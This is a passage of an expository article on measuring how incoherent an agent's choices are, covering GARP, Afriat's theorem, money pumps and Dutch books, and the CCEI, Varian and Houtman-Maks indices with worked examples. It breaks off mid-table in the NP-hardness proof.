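# Measuring how incoherent an agent is by the loss it can be made to suffer

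## Incoherent choices and how to detect them

An agent's choices are coherent when they are consistent with maximizing one fixed utility function, which assigns each option a number so that the agent always picks the available option with the highest number. Its credences (degrees of belief between 0 and 1) are coherent when they obey the laws of probability. If either is incoherent, someone who knows the agent's choices or credences can offer it a series of trades that it would accept individually but that together leave it worse off whatever happens. Philosophers and economists have long used this fact to argue that a rational agent ought to be coherent, and economists have also used it to measure incoherence. Hardly any real agent is perfectly coherent, so it is useful to know how incoherent an agent is. The exploitable loss, which is the amount an adversary could extract for certain,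 seems a natural unit for this.

One has to find an agent's incoherence before measuring it, whether the agent is a household whose purchases a supermarket has logged, a laboratory volunteer, or a language model answering questions about how it would spend a budget.

### What a purchase reveals

An observer can record the prices an agent faced and the bundle of goods it bought, but cannot observe its utility function. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed to work from such records alone. Suppose the agent bought bundle A when bundle B cost no more. The agent could have bought B instead, so economists call A *revealed preferred* to B. If B cost strictly less, the revealed preference is strict, because the agent chose A even though buying B would have left money to spare.

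*Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah, 2024) spells out the one assumption this inference needs. Close to every bundle there must be another that the agent likes better, a condition called local non-satiation. Without it, no purchases could be shown to be incoherent, because a utility function that gives every bundle the same number fits any purchases. With it, an agent that bought A when B was cheaper could have afforded something slightly better than B, so A must be strictly better than B.

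Two purchases contradict each other when each bundle is revealed preferred to the other and at least one of the preferences is strict. The weak axiom of revealed preference (WARP) rules out such contradictions. But a contradiction can also run through a longer chain, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A. The generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) rules out contradictions in chains of any length. It requires that if a chain of revealed preferences leads from bundle X to bundle Y, then X was not strictly cheaper than Y when the agent bought Y.

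That a utility maximizer satisfies GARP is easy to see. Utility can only stay level or fall along a chain of revealed preferences, and a strict link back to the start would require the starting bundle to have more utility than itself. The surprising part is the converse, which the economist S. N. Afriat proved in 1967. Afriat's theorem states that a finite record of prices and purchases satisfies GARP if and only if some continuous, concave and strictly increasing utility function fits it, in the sense that every bundle bought has at least as much utility as anything else the agent could have afforded at the time. (Concave means, roughly, that more of the same adds less and less.)

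A set of inequalities connects the two halves of the theorem. For each observation $t$, with prices $p_t$ and purchased bundle $x_t$, one looks for a utility level $u_t$ and a positive number $\lambda_t$, the worth to the agent of one more unit of money at that moment, such that for every pair of observations $s$ and $t$

$$u_s \le u_t + \lambda_t \, p_t \cdot (x_s - x_t).$$

The product $p_t \cdot (x_s - x_t)$ is how much more bundle $s$ would have cost than the bundle the agent took, at the prices of observation $t$. If bundle $s$ was cheaper, the product is negative, and bundle $s$ must have correspondingly lower utility than the bundle the agent took. Numbers that satisfy all the inequalities exist exactly when GARP holds. They give a utility function that fits the choices, in which the utility of any bundle $x$ is the smallest value of $u_t + \lambda_t \, p_t \cdot (x - x_t)$ over all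 observations.

Because the theorem holds in both directions, GARP captures everything that utility maximization implies about a record of purchases. Andrews (2026) points out in *Revealed Rationality* that if an agent passes, no further test of the same data can show that its purchases are inconsistent with utility maximization. The agent may still be choosing badly, because many utility functions may fit the same record, and all of them may be terrible ones to maximize.

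### The money pump and the Dutch book

*Money Pumps and Bounded Rationality* (Lanier, Polisson and Quah, 2024) gives an example with two goods. When the goods cost 1 and 2, an agent buys one unit of the first and two of the second, written (1, 2), and pays 5. When they cost 2 and 1, it buys (2, 1) and again pays 5. Each time, the other bundle would have cost only 4.

Suppose an adversary meets the agent when it holds (2, 1) and the prices are 1 and 2. At these prices the agent chose (1, 2) for 5 over (2, 1) for 4, so it will trade (2, 1) and one unit of money for (1, 2). When the prices change to 2 and 1, it will trade (1, 2) and another unit of money for (2, 1). It then has the goods it started with and 2 units less money. A series of trades like this, each acceptable to the agent, is called a money pump. Lanier and colleagues note that the agent loses money even without an adversary, because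 it spent 10 on two bundles that it could have bought for 8 in the opposite order.

Not every money pump is evidence against the agent. In another of their examples, the agent buys (1, 1) when both goods cost 1 and (2, 2) when both cost 2. An adversary who trades the bundles back and forth loses 2 in the first round and gains 4 in the second, so the agent loses 2 overall. Yet the choices satisfy GARP and fit an ordinary utility function, because the larger bundle was beyond the agent's budget the first time. The goods might be festive ones, which people buy more of during the holidays even though they are more expensive then. GARP excludes only pumps in which the adversary gains in at least one round and loses in none.

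Incoherent credences also expose an agent to a sure loss. Treat a credence as the price at which the agent would buy or sell a bet that pays 1 if the event happens. Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.6 that it will rain tomorrow and 0.6 that it will not. An adversary sells it both bets for 1.2. Exactly one bet pays out, so the agent loses 0.2 whatever the weather. If the credences were both 0.4, the adversary would buy both bets from the agent for 0.8 and collect 1. Such a profit is impossible only if the two credences sum to 1. A Dutch book is a set of bets that are each fair by the agent's credences but together lose the agent money whatever happens. Bruno de Finetti proved that no Dutch book exists against a set of credences if and only if some probability measure agrees with all of them. His theorem is the counterpart for credences of Afriat's theorem for choices. Andrews treats the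 two theorems as instances of one pattern, in which a check on behaviour alone determines whether any coherent objective or belief could lie behind it.

### Finding a violation, step by step

Choices can be checked for incoherence mechanically. Lanier and colleagues add one purchase to their first example, making a data set that is small enough to work through by hand but can still distinguish between the various measures of incoherence. The agent buys (1, 2) at prices (1, 2), then (2, 1) at prices (2, 1), then (5/3, 5/3), again at prices (2, 1).

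The first step is to work out what every bundle would have cost at every set of prices.

| | Bundle 1: (1, 2) | Bundle 2: (2, 1) | Bundle 3: (5/3, 5/3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prices at observation 1: (1, 2) | **5** | 4 | 5 |
| Prices at observation 2: (2, 1) | 4 | **5** | 5 |
| Prices at observation 3: (2, 1) | 4 | 5 | **5** |

The bold figures on the diagonal are what the agent paid. Each revealed preference is an arrow from the bundle bought to an alternative whose figure is no larger than the bold one in the same row. The arrow is strict if the alternative was cheaper. Here every comparison yields an arrow. The arrows from 1 to 2, from 2 to 1 and from 3 to 1 are strict (4 against 5), and those from 1 to 3, from 2 to 3 and from 3 to 2 are ties (5 against 5).

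The next step is to add the indirect preferences, those that run through a chain. Talla Nobibon, Smeulders and Spieksma describe the usual procedure in *A Note on Testing Axioms of Revealed Preference*. It stores the arrows as a square matrix, with a 1 wherever there is an arrow and a 0 elsewhere, then computes the matrix's transitive closure with Stephen Warshall's algorithm. The algorithm takes each observation $k$ in turn as a stopover. For every pair $i$ and $j$, if there is an arrow from $i$ to $k$ and another from $k$ to $j$, it adds an arrow from $i$ to $j$. After one pass for each observation, the matrix has a 1 for $i$ and $j$ exactly when some chain leads from $i$ to $j$.

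The final step is to check whether, for any pair, a chain leads from $i$ to $j$ and a strict arrow from the original table leads from $j$ back to $i$. One such pair is enough to violate GARP. In the example, a preference leads from 1 to 2 and a strict arrow leads from 2 to 1, so the data violate GARP. Afriat's inequalities therefore have no solution. Observation 1 requires $u_2 \le u_1 - \lambda_1$ and observation 2 requires $u_1 \le u_2 - \lambda_2$. Adding the two gives $\lambda_1 + \lambda_2 \le 0$, which is impossible when both are positive.

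Three bundles with arrows in both directions between every pair form five cycles. Four of them contain a strict arrow and so violate GARP: the cycle between 1 and 2, the cycle between 1 and 3, and the two loops through all three bundles, one in each direction. The fifth cycle, between 2 and 3, contains only ties. The agent bought these two bundles at the same prices and for the same total cost, so it may not care which it gets.

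The closure added nothing in this case, because all the arrows were there from the start. An example with three goods shows why it is needed. Suppose an agent buys one unit of good 1 at prices (2, 1, 3), one unit of good 2 at prices (3, 2, 1) and one unit of good 3 at prices (1, 3, 2). It pays 2 each time, when one of the other two bundles would have cost 1 and the other 3. This gives strict arrows from 1 to 2, from 2 to 3 and from 3 to 1. No two purchases contradict each other, so WARP holds. Warshall's algorithm adds an arrow from 1 to 3 by way of 2, which forms a cycle with the strict arrow from 3 to 1, so GARP fails.

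With only two goods, checking pairs of choices is enough, because every minimal cycle has length two, ties aside. *Testing Consumer Rationality using Perfect Graphs and Oriented Discs*, by Boodaghians and Vetta, gives a short geometric proof. Longer cycles may matter little in practice even with more goods. In *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, Echenique, Lee and Shum searched the food purchases of 494 American households and found 395 with a contradictory pair. Allowing cycles of three and four observations added only one household. However, *A Rationalization of the Weak Axiom of Revealed Preference* (2019) cites work on British expenditure data in which the population's choices generally violate GARP but pass a test that compares only pairs.

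Testing GARP takes little computing time. The number of steps in Warshall's algorithm grows with the cube of the number of observations, reaching about 125,000 for 50 purchases. Talla Nobibon and colleagues found a method whose steps grow only with the square. It sorts the observations into groups within which a chain leads from every member to every other, and GARP fails exactly when a strict arrow lies inside a group. In the running example, all three observations form one group containing three strict arrows, so GARP fails.

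Papers define WARP differently, which matters when comparing their results. Here it means GARP restricted to two observations, as Echenique and colleagues define it. Other economists call this version WGARP and reserve the name WARP for a stricter rule that allows no ties between different bundles. Talla Nobibon and colleagues use the stricter rule, under which observations 2 and 3 of the running example would count as a violation.

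### What the test needs and what it assumes

The test requires prices for every good at every observation, including goods the agent did not buy, because each arrow depends on what another bundle would have cost. It also requires budgets that cross. If the agent could afford on one occasion everything it could afford on another, and it spent its full budget both times, the two purchases cannot contradict each other. Records in which income varies a lot but relative prices barely change therefore contain few opportunities to fail the test.

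Adding goods also makes GARP easier to pass. Crawford and Tian (2026), in *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions*, prove that, for a fixed number of observations and under mild conditions on prices, the share of all possible behaviour that passes GARP approaches 100 percent exponentially fast as goods are added. A cycle requires at least one purchase in which spending leans heavily towards goods that were relatively cheap at another observation's prices, and when there are many goods, few of the possible ways to divide a budget lean that far. In simulations with price variation like that in supermarket data, more than 90 percent of possible behaviour passes with 10 observations of 9 goods. With 50 observations it takes more goods to reach such levels, but the share is still 95 percent by 20 goods. A pass on a record with many goods and few observations is therefore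 almost no evidence of coherence. A failure on such a record is still evidence of incoherence, and real shoppers do fail where random spending rarely would. Echenique and colleagues found that random spending on the budgets of the 494 American households would have produced only three or four violators on average.

A failure shows that an agent is incoherent only if three assumptions hold, and each of them can break.

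The test assumes that a shopper has one utility function throughout, though the purchases stretch over months or years. A shopper who gives up meat in March can fail GARP without making any choice she would call a mistake. Echenique and colleagues show that an agent switching between two utility functions can violate WARP after arbitrarily small price changes. They looked for such switching in purchases of ice cream, which people buy mostly in summer, and found no sign of it. An adversary could have extracted 1.52 percent of spending when they compared summer with winter, and 2.16 percent when they compared winter with spring, when demand is low in both seasons. The result is less reassuring about slower changes in taste, such as those that follow a new baby or a diagnosis. For language models, Andrews suggests fixing one role for each batch of questions and testing consistency only within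 it, since there is no clear reason why a model should have the same utility function when it plays a grocery shopper as when it plays an investor.

The observer also has to know the prices the agent faced. Echenique and colleagues used shelf prices, which applied to 86 percent of transactions. Most of the other transactions involved coupons, and the supermarket data record a coupon only when a shopper redeemed it, so the observer can't tell what a basket would have cost a household with an unused coupon. They also had to drop about an eighth of all purchases because the price of the brand was missing in some period. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?*, had data detailed enough to compute separate prices of meat and vegetables for each shopper and month. But the meat price, for example, is an average over the cuts the shopper bought, so it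 depends partly on that person's choices. Laboratory experiments avoid this problem because the experimenter sets the prices.

No data set contains everything an agent buys, so the goods in it have to be separable from the rest of spending, meaning that what the agent buys elsewhere may affect how much it has left for these goods but not how it ranks bundles of them. Echenique and colleagues assume this for food, and Chen and colleagues for meat and vegetables alone. Both therefore test coherence and separability together, and a violation may come from a failure of either. Assuming separability is attractive because it makes the test harder to pass. Crawford and Tian calculate that with 24 goods and 10 observations, practically all possible behaviour passes, but at most 7 percent does if the goods are treated as six separable groups of four. However, the extra failures may then be partly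 due to a wrong grouping rather than to incoherence.

### From a verdict to a degree

Even with good data and sound assumptions, GARP gives only a yes or a no, and for long records the answer is usually no. Of the 494 households, 396 violated GARP at some point in 26 four-week periods. Chen and colleagues followed 1,055 Chinese supermarket customers for 24 months and found that 15.5 percent had no violation; when the same people made 22 investment choices in an experiment, 28.2 percent had none. *GARP-EFM* (Aguiar and Kashaev, 2026) reports 20 coherent participants out of 154 in an experiment with 50 choices among three goods. Short records pass much more often. *Goodness-of-Fit for Revealed Preference Tests* (Varian, 1990) examined seven weeks of purchases by 38 hospital patients who earned and spent tokens, and only 9 of them violated GARP. There is little reason to think that the patients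 were more coherent than the shoppers. New observations can add arrows but cannot remove them, so a violation is permanent, and an agent that errs now and then will eventually fail if it is observed for long enough.

We learn little about an agent from a verdict that depends so much on the length of the record. The verdict is also the same for an agent one token away from coherence and an agent that throws away a fifth of its budget every week. The researchers who ran the token experiment reported that an error of a single token would have been enough to account for the violation in at least five of their subjects. Economists have therefore proposed several numerical measures instead. Afriat's critical cost efficiency index (CCEI) measures how far one would have to scale down all the agent's budgets before the contradictions disappear. The Houtman-Maks index is based on how many choices one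 would have to remove before the rest are coherent. The money pump index is based on how much money an adversary could take from the agent.

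## Afriat's index: how much slack the choices need

If an agent buys one bundle when another would have cost a penny less, that is only weak evidence that it prefers the first. But GARP gives this comparison as much weight as one in which the other bundle was half the price. The critical cost efficiency index (CCEI) ignores comparisons in which the agent could have saved only a little, and measures how large a saving we have to ignore before the remaining comparisons satisfy GARP.

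### Relaxing the comparisons

Let $e$ be a number between 0 and 1. Bundle $k$ is revealed preferred to bundle $l$ at level $e$ if

$$e \, p_k \cdot x_k \ge p_k \cdot x_l,$$

and strictly so if the left side is larger. At level 1 this is the ordinary definition. At level 0.9, a purchase counts as evidence against another bundle only if that bundle would have cost at most 90 percent of what the agent paid. Lowering $e$ can remove arrows but never adds any, so a record that satisfies GARP at one level also satisfies it at every lower level. At level 0 no arrows are left and every record passes. The CCEI is the supremum of the levels at which the record passes, meaning the point up to which it passes, whether or not it still passes at that point itself.

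Afriat's theorem carries over to the relaxed test. As Polisson and Quah (2024) set out in *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index*, a record satisfies GARP at level $e$ exactly when some continuous and strictly increasing utility function gives each bundle bought at least as much utility as any bundle costing up to $e$ times what the agent spent. The inequalities from the original theorem need only one change, with $e\,x_t$ replacing $x_t$:

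$$u_s \le u_t + \lambda_t \, p_t \cdot (x_s - e\,x_t).$$

Afriat first circulated his theorem in a 1964 discussion paper, *The Construction of Utility Functions from Expenditure Data*, which a journal published in 1967. The published paper contains a condition he called cyclical consistency, which is equivalent to GARP. In 1972 he measured the inefficiency of firms, and in 1973 he applied the same idea to consumers and named the index. Varian (1990), in *Goodness-of-Fit in Optimizing Models*, traces the single efficiency number to the 1967 paper, while Polisson and Quah credit the 1973 paper. The idea is easier to grasp for firms because their output can be observed. A firm is inefficient if cheaper inputs would have given the same output. Nobody can observe how much utility a consumer gets from a purchase, and much of the disagreement about what the index means comes from this difference.

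### Computing the index

As $e$ falls from 1, an arrow from $k$ to $l$ disappears when $e$ drops below the ratio of what bundle $l$ would have cost to what the agent paid for bundle $k$. The arrows stay the same between consecutive ratios, so the index must equal one of these ratios or 1. In the running example, the agent spent 5 on each of the three purchases, so dividing each row of the cost table by 5 gives the following ratios.

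| | Bundle 1 | Bundle 2 | Bundle 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation 1 | | 0.8 | 1 |
| Observation 2 | 0.8 | | 1 |
| Observation 3 | 0.8 | 1 | |

The index must therefore be 0.8 or 1. The data fail GARP at level 1 and at every level between 0.8 and 1, because at all these levels there are strict arrows from 1 to 2 and from 2 to 1. At 0.8 both arrows become ties and the data pass, so the CCEI is 0.8.

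When there are more observations, a binary search avoids trying every ratio in turn. In *Goodness of fit measures for revealed preference tests*, Cherchye, De Rock and colleagues sort the ratios, run the GARP test at the median, discard the half that the result rules out, and repeat. For 50 purchases there are 2,450 ratios, and about 12 tests are enough. The running time is polynomial, roughly $n^{2.376} \log n$ for $n$ observations. Cherchye and colleagues knew of no earlier published algorithm that found the index exactly in polynomial time, although economists had generally assumed that it was easy to compute. The older method, which Varian describes, searches for $e$ itself by trying 1, then 1/2, then 1/4 or 3/4, and so on. Ten tests bring it to within a thousandth of the true value.

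The exact search has one trap. Cherchye and colleagues give an example of two purchases with ratios of 0.5 and 0.6. The data pass at every level below 0.6 but fail at 0.6, where one arrow is a tie and the other is still strict. The index is 0.6 all the same, because it is a supremum, so a failure at a ratio does not rule that ratio out. One can avoid the trap by testing just below each candidate: keep only the arrows whose ratio is strictly smaller than the candidate, and check whether they form any cycle. The CCEI is the largest candidate for which they form none. This amounts to the formula

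$$\text{CCEI} = \min_{\text{cycles}} \; \max_{k \to l \text{ in the cycle}} \; \frac{p_k \cdot x_l}{p_k \cdot x_k},$$

with a value of 1 if the data contain no cycle at all. To break a cycle it is enough to remove one arrow, and the cheapest one to remove is the arrow with the highest ratio, where the agent could have saved least. The index comes from the cycle for which even this cheapest removal takes the most slack.

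### Does 0.8 mean that the agent wasted 20 percent?

Solving the relaxed inequalities for the running example at level 0.8 gives a utility function equal to the smaller of $x + 2y$ and $2x + y$, where $x$ and $y$ are the amounts of the first and second goods. The three bundles have utilities of 4, 4 and 5. At the first prices the agent could have reached a utility of 4 by spending 4, but it spent 5. The same is true of the second purchase, but it wasted nothing on the third. So under this utility function the agent never wasted more than 20 percent of what it spent on a purchase.

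No other utility function can bring that maximum below 20 percent. If a function ranks bundle 2 at least as high as bundle 1, the agent could have saved 1 on its first purchase by taking bundle 2. If it ranks bundle 1 higher, the agent could have saved 1 on its second purchase by taking bundle 1.

Economists often say, more loosely, that an agent with a CCEI of 0.8 wastes 20 percent of its income. In his study of the hospital patients, Varian explained the index as allowing the consumer to "waste" a fraction $1 - e$ of income at each observation. Dziewulski called this interpretation appealing in the 2018 version of *Just-noticeable difference as a behavioural foundation of the critical cost-efficiency index*, but in the published version of 2020 he wrote that the index was ad hoc and lacked an appealing economic interpretation.

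Echenique (2021) questions the popular reading of the index in *On the meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index*. Two purchases show the problem. Suppose an agent buys (0.4, 0.8) at prices (0.5, 1) and (1, 0) at prices (1, 0.5), spending 1 each time.

| | Bundle (0.4, 0.8) | Bundle (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Prices (0.5, 1) | **1** | 0.5 |
| Prices (1, 0.5) | 0.8 | **1** |

The only cycle has ratios of 0.5 and 0.8, so the CCEI is 0.8. But if the agent had bought the same two bundles in the opposite order, it would have paid 1.3 instead of 2, saving 0.7, or 35 percent. An adversary could also take that 0.7 by trading one bundle for the other at each set of prices. The first two purchases of the running example also have a CCEI of 0.8, but the same kind of trades there yield only 20 percent of spending.

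Polisson and Quah defend the index by stating more carefully what the agent wastes. They call purchases cost-rationalizable at level $e$ if there is a utility function under which, at every observation, any bundle at least as good as the one bought would have cost at least $e$ times what the agent paid. They prove that for continuous and increasing utility functions this condition is equivalent to the relaxed version of GARP. If $w_t(U)$ is the share of its spending at observation $t$ that the agent could have saved while reaching the same utility according to $U$, then

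$$1 - \text{CCEI} = \inf_U \, \max_t \, w_t(U).$$

A CCEI of 0.9 therefore means that, for some utility function, the agent could not have saved materially more than 10 percent at any observation. It also means that, for every utility function, there is at least one observation where the agent could have saved 10 percent, or as near to that as one likes.

On this definition, money saved by buying the same bundles in a different order doesn't count, because reordering changes when the agent gets each level of utility. In Polisson and Quah's example of the festive purchases, described earlier, reversing the order would save 2 out of 10, yet the choices are coherent and the CCEI is 1. So the fact that an agent could have saved money by reordering its purchases is not, by itself, evidence of incoherence.

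The defence gives the index a precise meaning, but that meaning contradicts the popular reading. In the example with the 35 percent saving, under some utility functions the first purchase wasted nothing and the second barely more than 20 percent, so the agent wasted about 10 percent of its total spending. If it actually prefers (1, 0), it wasted at least half of its first budget. An adversary could extract 35 percent of the total, with a gain on both trades, which is not possible with the festive purchases. The 20 percent describes only the agent's worst purchase, under the utility function for which the worst purchase wastes the least, so the CCEI does not measure the exploitable loss.

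Whether we should expect an agent to be cost efficient depends partly on the data. A household can spend the money it saves on food elsewhere, so Polisson and Quah think we should expect it to buy food efficiently. In an experiment, the budget may have no use outside the task. They interpret a CCEI of 0.9 in that setting to mean that, in at least one round, the experimenter could have cut the subject's budget by almost 10 percent and the subject could still have reached the same utility.

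### A limit on telling bundles apart

Dziewulski interprets the index without assuming any waste. His agent has a stable underlying preference but cannot always tell which of two bundles it likes better. It strictly prefers $x$ to $y$ only if the utility of $x$ exceeds that of $y$ by more than some threshold. As a result, it may be unable to tell A from B, or B from C, and yet clearly prefer A to C. No utility function can represent such choices in the ordinary way, because if A and B had equal utility, and B and C did too, then A and C would also have equal utility.

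He measures the agent's sensitivity by how much one has to enlarge a bundle, keeping the proportions of the goods the same, before the agent is sure to notice that it is better. This follows the Weber-Fechner law in the study of perception, according to which people notice a change in a stimulus such as weight or brightness only when the ratio of the two intensities is large enough. If $\lambda$ is the smallest such factor that can account for all the choices, then

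$$\text{CCEI} = \frac{1}{\lambda}.$$

The agent in the running example has a CCEI of 0.8, so it behaves like one that reliably notices an improvement only when a bundle grows by 25 percent.

Dziewulski calculated these thresholds for 1,182 Dutch adults from an experiment that Choi, Kariv, Müller and Silverman published in 2014. Each participant divided 25 budgets between two assets, only one of which would pay out, with equal probability. The choices of 951 participants violated GARP, and the mean CCEI was 0.881. The median threshold was 7.5 percent, and the mean was 18 percent.

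The equivalence is mathematical, so we cannot tell from the index alone whether an agent has trouble telling bundles apart or wastes money for some other reason. An agent that occasionally picks at random also has a value of $\lambda$. The cause matters when deciding how to respond to a low score. Clearer information about the options might help an agent that has trouble telling them apart, but an agent that knows which bundle is better and still overpays has a different problem.

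### Where the index misleads

Because removing one arrow is enough to break a cycle, the CCEI is insensitive to how bad the other choices in the cycle were. In the example with the 35 percent saving, the ratio of 0.5 could fall to 0.1 and the index would still be 0.8. The agent would then have paid ten times the price of a bundle that, judging by its other purchase, it prefers. Echenique shows that one agent can have less stable preferences than another and still have a higher CCEI.

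A single choice can also determine the value for a whole record. The lowest index among Varian's 38 hospital patients was 0.81, for subject 29. When Varian calculated the slack for each week separately, one of this patient's weeks required a level of 0.81, another required 0.99, and the remaining five needed no slack. In the whole experiment, only 14 of the patients' weekly choices needed any. A patient who had made the same mistake every week could have had the same index as subject 29. Longer records make this problem worse, because adding choices can only lower the CCEI or leave it unchanged. Two agents are therefore comparable on this index only if they faced similar numbers of similar budgets.

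The index can also equal 1, its perfect value, when the choices are incoherent. This happens in the running example if we drop the second purchase. At the first prices, bundle 3 would have cost exactly as much as the bundle the agent bought, which gives a tie. At the third prices, bundle 1 would have cost 4 when the agent paid 5, which gives a strict arrow back. The two purchases therefore violate GARP. But the tie and the cycle both disappear for any $e$ below 1, so the CCEI is 1 even though an adversary could still extract 1 from an agent that spent 10.

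Murphy and Banerjee (2015), in *A caveat for the application of the critical cost efficiency index*, call these cases cost efficient violations. They reviewed four experimental studies, and in three of them such cases made up most of the violations. A tie of this kind arises when an agent picks a bundle exactly where two budget lines cross. This should be rare when prices vary at random, but it can easily happen when an experimenter sets round prices and subjects choose whole numbers of tokens. Murphy and Banerjee suggest designing experiments so that such cases are impossible or less likely. Anyone who reports a CCEI should also report whether the data satisfy GARP, because a CCEI of 1 does not establish that they do.

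Chen, Lanier and Quah (2024) prove in *Goodness-of-fit and utility estimation* that every index must have either this defect or another. An index is accurate if it gives a perfect score to coherent data and to no other data, and continuous if tiny changes in the data never make it jump. No index can be both. The two purchases just described show why. If the agent had used its third budget to buy slightly less of the first good and correspondingly more of the second, Bundle 3 would have been just too expensive at the first prices, however small the change. The tie would be gone, and the data would satisfy GARP. An accurate index must give a perfect score to all these altered records but not to the original, so it has to jump.

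The CCEI is continuous and therefore inaccurate, meaning that it can equal 1 even when the data are incoherent. Chen, Lanier and Quah show that this happens only when arbitrarily small changes to the bundles would make the data coherent, but they do not consider the problem negligible. An agent in this position wastes something under every utility function, and although the amount can be tiny, the loss adds up if the agent repeats such choices. A record with many such cycles also gets the same perfect score as a record with one. The Houtman-Maks index and the money pump index register every violation, but they can change abruptly when a purchase changes slightly. If many agents in a study are near the border between coherence and incoherence, the results will depend on which type of index the researcher chose, and Chen, Lanier and Quah see no principled way to decide between them.

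### Varian's index: separate slack for each choice

Afriat's index applies the same slack to every observation, although most of them may not need it. Varian proposed to give each observation $t$ its own level $e_t$ and to keep these levels as close to 1 as possible overall. With squared distances, one looks for the levels that minimize

$$\sum_t (1 - e_t)^2$$

while the data satisfy GARP at those levels. He described $1 - e_t$ as a margin of error. If $e_t$ is 0.9 and another bundle would have cost only 5 percent less, the difference is too small to conclude that the agent preferred what it bought. Squaring is only one option. Cherchye and colleagues point out that raising the exponent gives more weight to the largest slack, and that in the limit, once one takes the corresponding root of the sum, only the largest counts and the result is Afriat's index.

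In the running example, it is enough to set the first level just below 0.8 and leave the other two at 1. This removes all the arrows from observation 1, and the only cycle left is the harmless tie between 2 and 3. The sum of squares is 0.04, compared with 0.12 if all three purchases get the slack that Afriat's index implies, because the agent's two acceptable purchases now add nothing to it.

The difference can be large in real data. When Dziewulski let the threshold vary from choice to choice for the Dutch participants, the median participant needed an average threshold of only 0.5 percent, compared with 7.5 percent when one threshold had to cover all 25 choices. The typical participant's low CCEI was therefore mostly due to a few choices, and the 7.5 percent figure alone would give a much worse impression of how these people usually choose.

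Separate levels are also not a fully reliable way to identify the choices at fault, which was one of Varian's aims. In the running example, we could instead put the slack on the second purchase, with a negligible amount on the first to remove its tie with bundle 3. The total would be the same in the limit. We can tell from the data that bundles 1 and 2 cannot both have been good choices, but not which one was the mistake.

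Subject 29's record shows the same problem. Varian first calculated for each week how cheaply the patient could have bought some bundle that the chain of revealed preferences ranks at least as high as the one chosen. Weeks 1, 2 and 5 were all very inefficient, with values of 0.64, 0.59 and 0.61. He then used an approximate procedure that repeatedly looks for cycles and breaks each where the least slack is needed. This put nearly all the slack on week 5 and rated weeks 1 and 2 as fully efficient, which doesn't show that the patient chose well in those two weeks.

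Varian's index also keeps two faults of the CCEI. It breaks a cycle wherever that takes the least slack, so in the example with the 35 percent saving it assigns a slack of about 0.2 to the second purchase and does not reflect the ratio of 0.5. It is continuous, so, as Chen, Lanier and Quah show, it gives a perfect score to the same borderline violations. Researchers who use it must choose how to combine the levels, and the choice can change how agents rank. It is also much harder to compute than the CCEI. The problem is NP-hard, so no known method is guaranteed to be fast on long records.

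## The Houtman-Maks index: how many choices must be discarded

In 1985 Martijn Houtman and J. A. H. Maks proposed a measure that counts choices, regardless of how much slack each one needs. Their index is the largest number of choices in a record that together satisfy GARP, which researchers usually report as a share of all the choices. If an agent made 20 choices and we have to discard at least 5 before the rest are coherent, its index is 15/20, or 0.75.

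In the running example, observation 1 contradicts each of the other two, so discarding only observation 2 or only observation 3 leaves a contradiction. If we discard observation 1, only ties connect the remaining two, so they satisfy GARP and the index is 2/3. The stricter version of WARP also counts the tie between observations 2 and 3 as a violation, so under it we could keep only one observation and the index would be 1/3. Anyone who reports the index should therefore say which axiom it refers to.

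The index is closely related to Varian's, except that each observation's level $e_t$ has to be exactly 0 or 1:

$$\text{HM} = \max \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} e_t \quad \text{such that the data satisfy GARP at these levels and every } e_t \in \{0,1\}.$$

Setting a purchase's level to 0 has the same effect as deleting the purchase, because no arrows then lead from it to other bundles, so no cycle can pass through it.

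### A count, with no money in it

*Testing for Rationality with Consumption Data* (Dean and Martin, 2011) compares two shoppers, here called Ann and Bob, who each spend 10 on two goods, first at prices (2, 2) and then at prices (3, 1).

| | Bought at (2, 2) | Possible saving | Bought at (3, 1) | Possible saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | (1, 4) | 2 | (3, 1) | 3 |
| Bob | (2, 3) | 2 | (3, 1) | 1 |

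The saving is what the shopper would have kept by taking the bundle from the other occasion. Both shoppers contradict themselves once, and we have to discard one of each shopper's two purchases, so both have an index of 1/2. But an adversary could take 5 from Ann and only 3 from Bob. The index would still be 1/2 if the savings were a cent or a hundred dollars, so we cannot infer the size of the exploitable loss from it.

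On the other hand, the Houtman-Maks index needs no prices, only a record of what the agent chose and what else it could have chosen. It can therefore measure incoherence in choices between job candidates or medical treatments, where there may be no price to scale down, whereas the CCEI and Varian's index apply only to purchases from budgets. The Houtman-Maks index is also robust to a single mistake. An agent that makes 49 coherent choices and one terrible one has an index of at least 0.98, while the one bad choice could determine the CCEI for the whole record.

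Purchases 1 and 3 of the running example, which have a CCEI of 1 when taken alone, have a Houtman-Maks index of only 1/2.

Demetry and Hjertstrand (2023) note in *Consistent subsets* that if each observation comes from a different person, the index gives the largest share of them who could have the same utility function. The calculation also yields a coherent set of choices, which researchers can then analyse on its own. As with Varian's index, they should be careful about calling the discarded choices mistakes, since several sets may tie for largest.

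### Why it is hard to compute

The obvious method is to discard each observation in turn, then each pair, then each group of three, until the rest satisfy GARP. Dean and Martin (2009), in *How Consistent are your Choice Data?*, work out how long this would take for 50 choices of which at most 41 are coherent together. The method has to rule out every subset of 42 or more first, which takes over 655 million checks.

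Computer scientists have good reason to think that no method is fast on every record. Think of the record as a graph, with a node for each observation and an arrow for each revealed preference. If there are no ties, the data satisfy GARP exactly when the arrows form no cycle. Discarding an observation removes its node and every arrow attached to it. To find the index, we therefore need the smallest set of nodes whose removal breaks all the cycles. This is the directed feedback vertex set problem, which is NP-hard: a method that solved it in polynomial time would also solve, in polynomial time, every problem whose answers are quick to check. (Those problems make up the class NP, and P is the class of problems that polynomial-time methods can solve.)

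This does not yet prove that the index is hard to compute, because the graphs that arise from purchases might all be easy ones. Cherchye and colleagues prove that it is hard by using a different problem, independent set, which is also NP-hard. Given some points and lines between them, the task is to find the largest set of points with no line between any two. For example, if the points are people we might invite to dinner and the lines connect people who have quarrelled, the task is to find the largest group in which no two people have quarrelled.

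The proof turns any such guest list into a shopping record with one good and one observation for each guest. In observation $i$, the agent buys one unit of good $i$ at a price of 1. Any other good $j$ costs a small amount, say 0.1, if guests $i$ and $j$ have quarrelled, and 2 if they have not. Suppose there are three guests, and guest 2 has quarrelled with both of the others.

| | Good 1 | Good 2 | Good 3 |
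|---|---|---|---|
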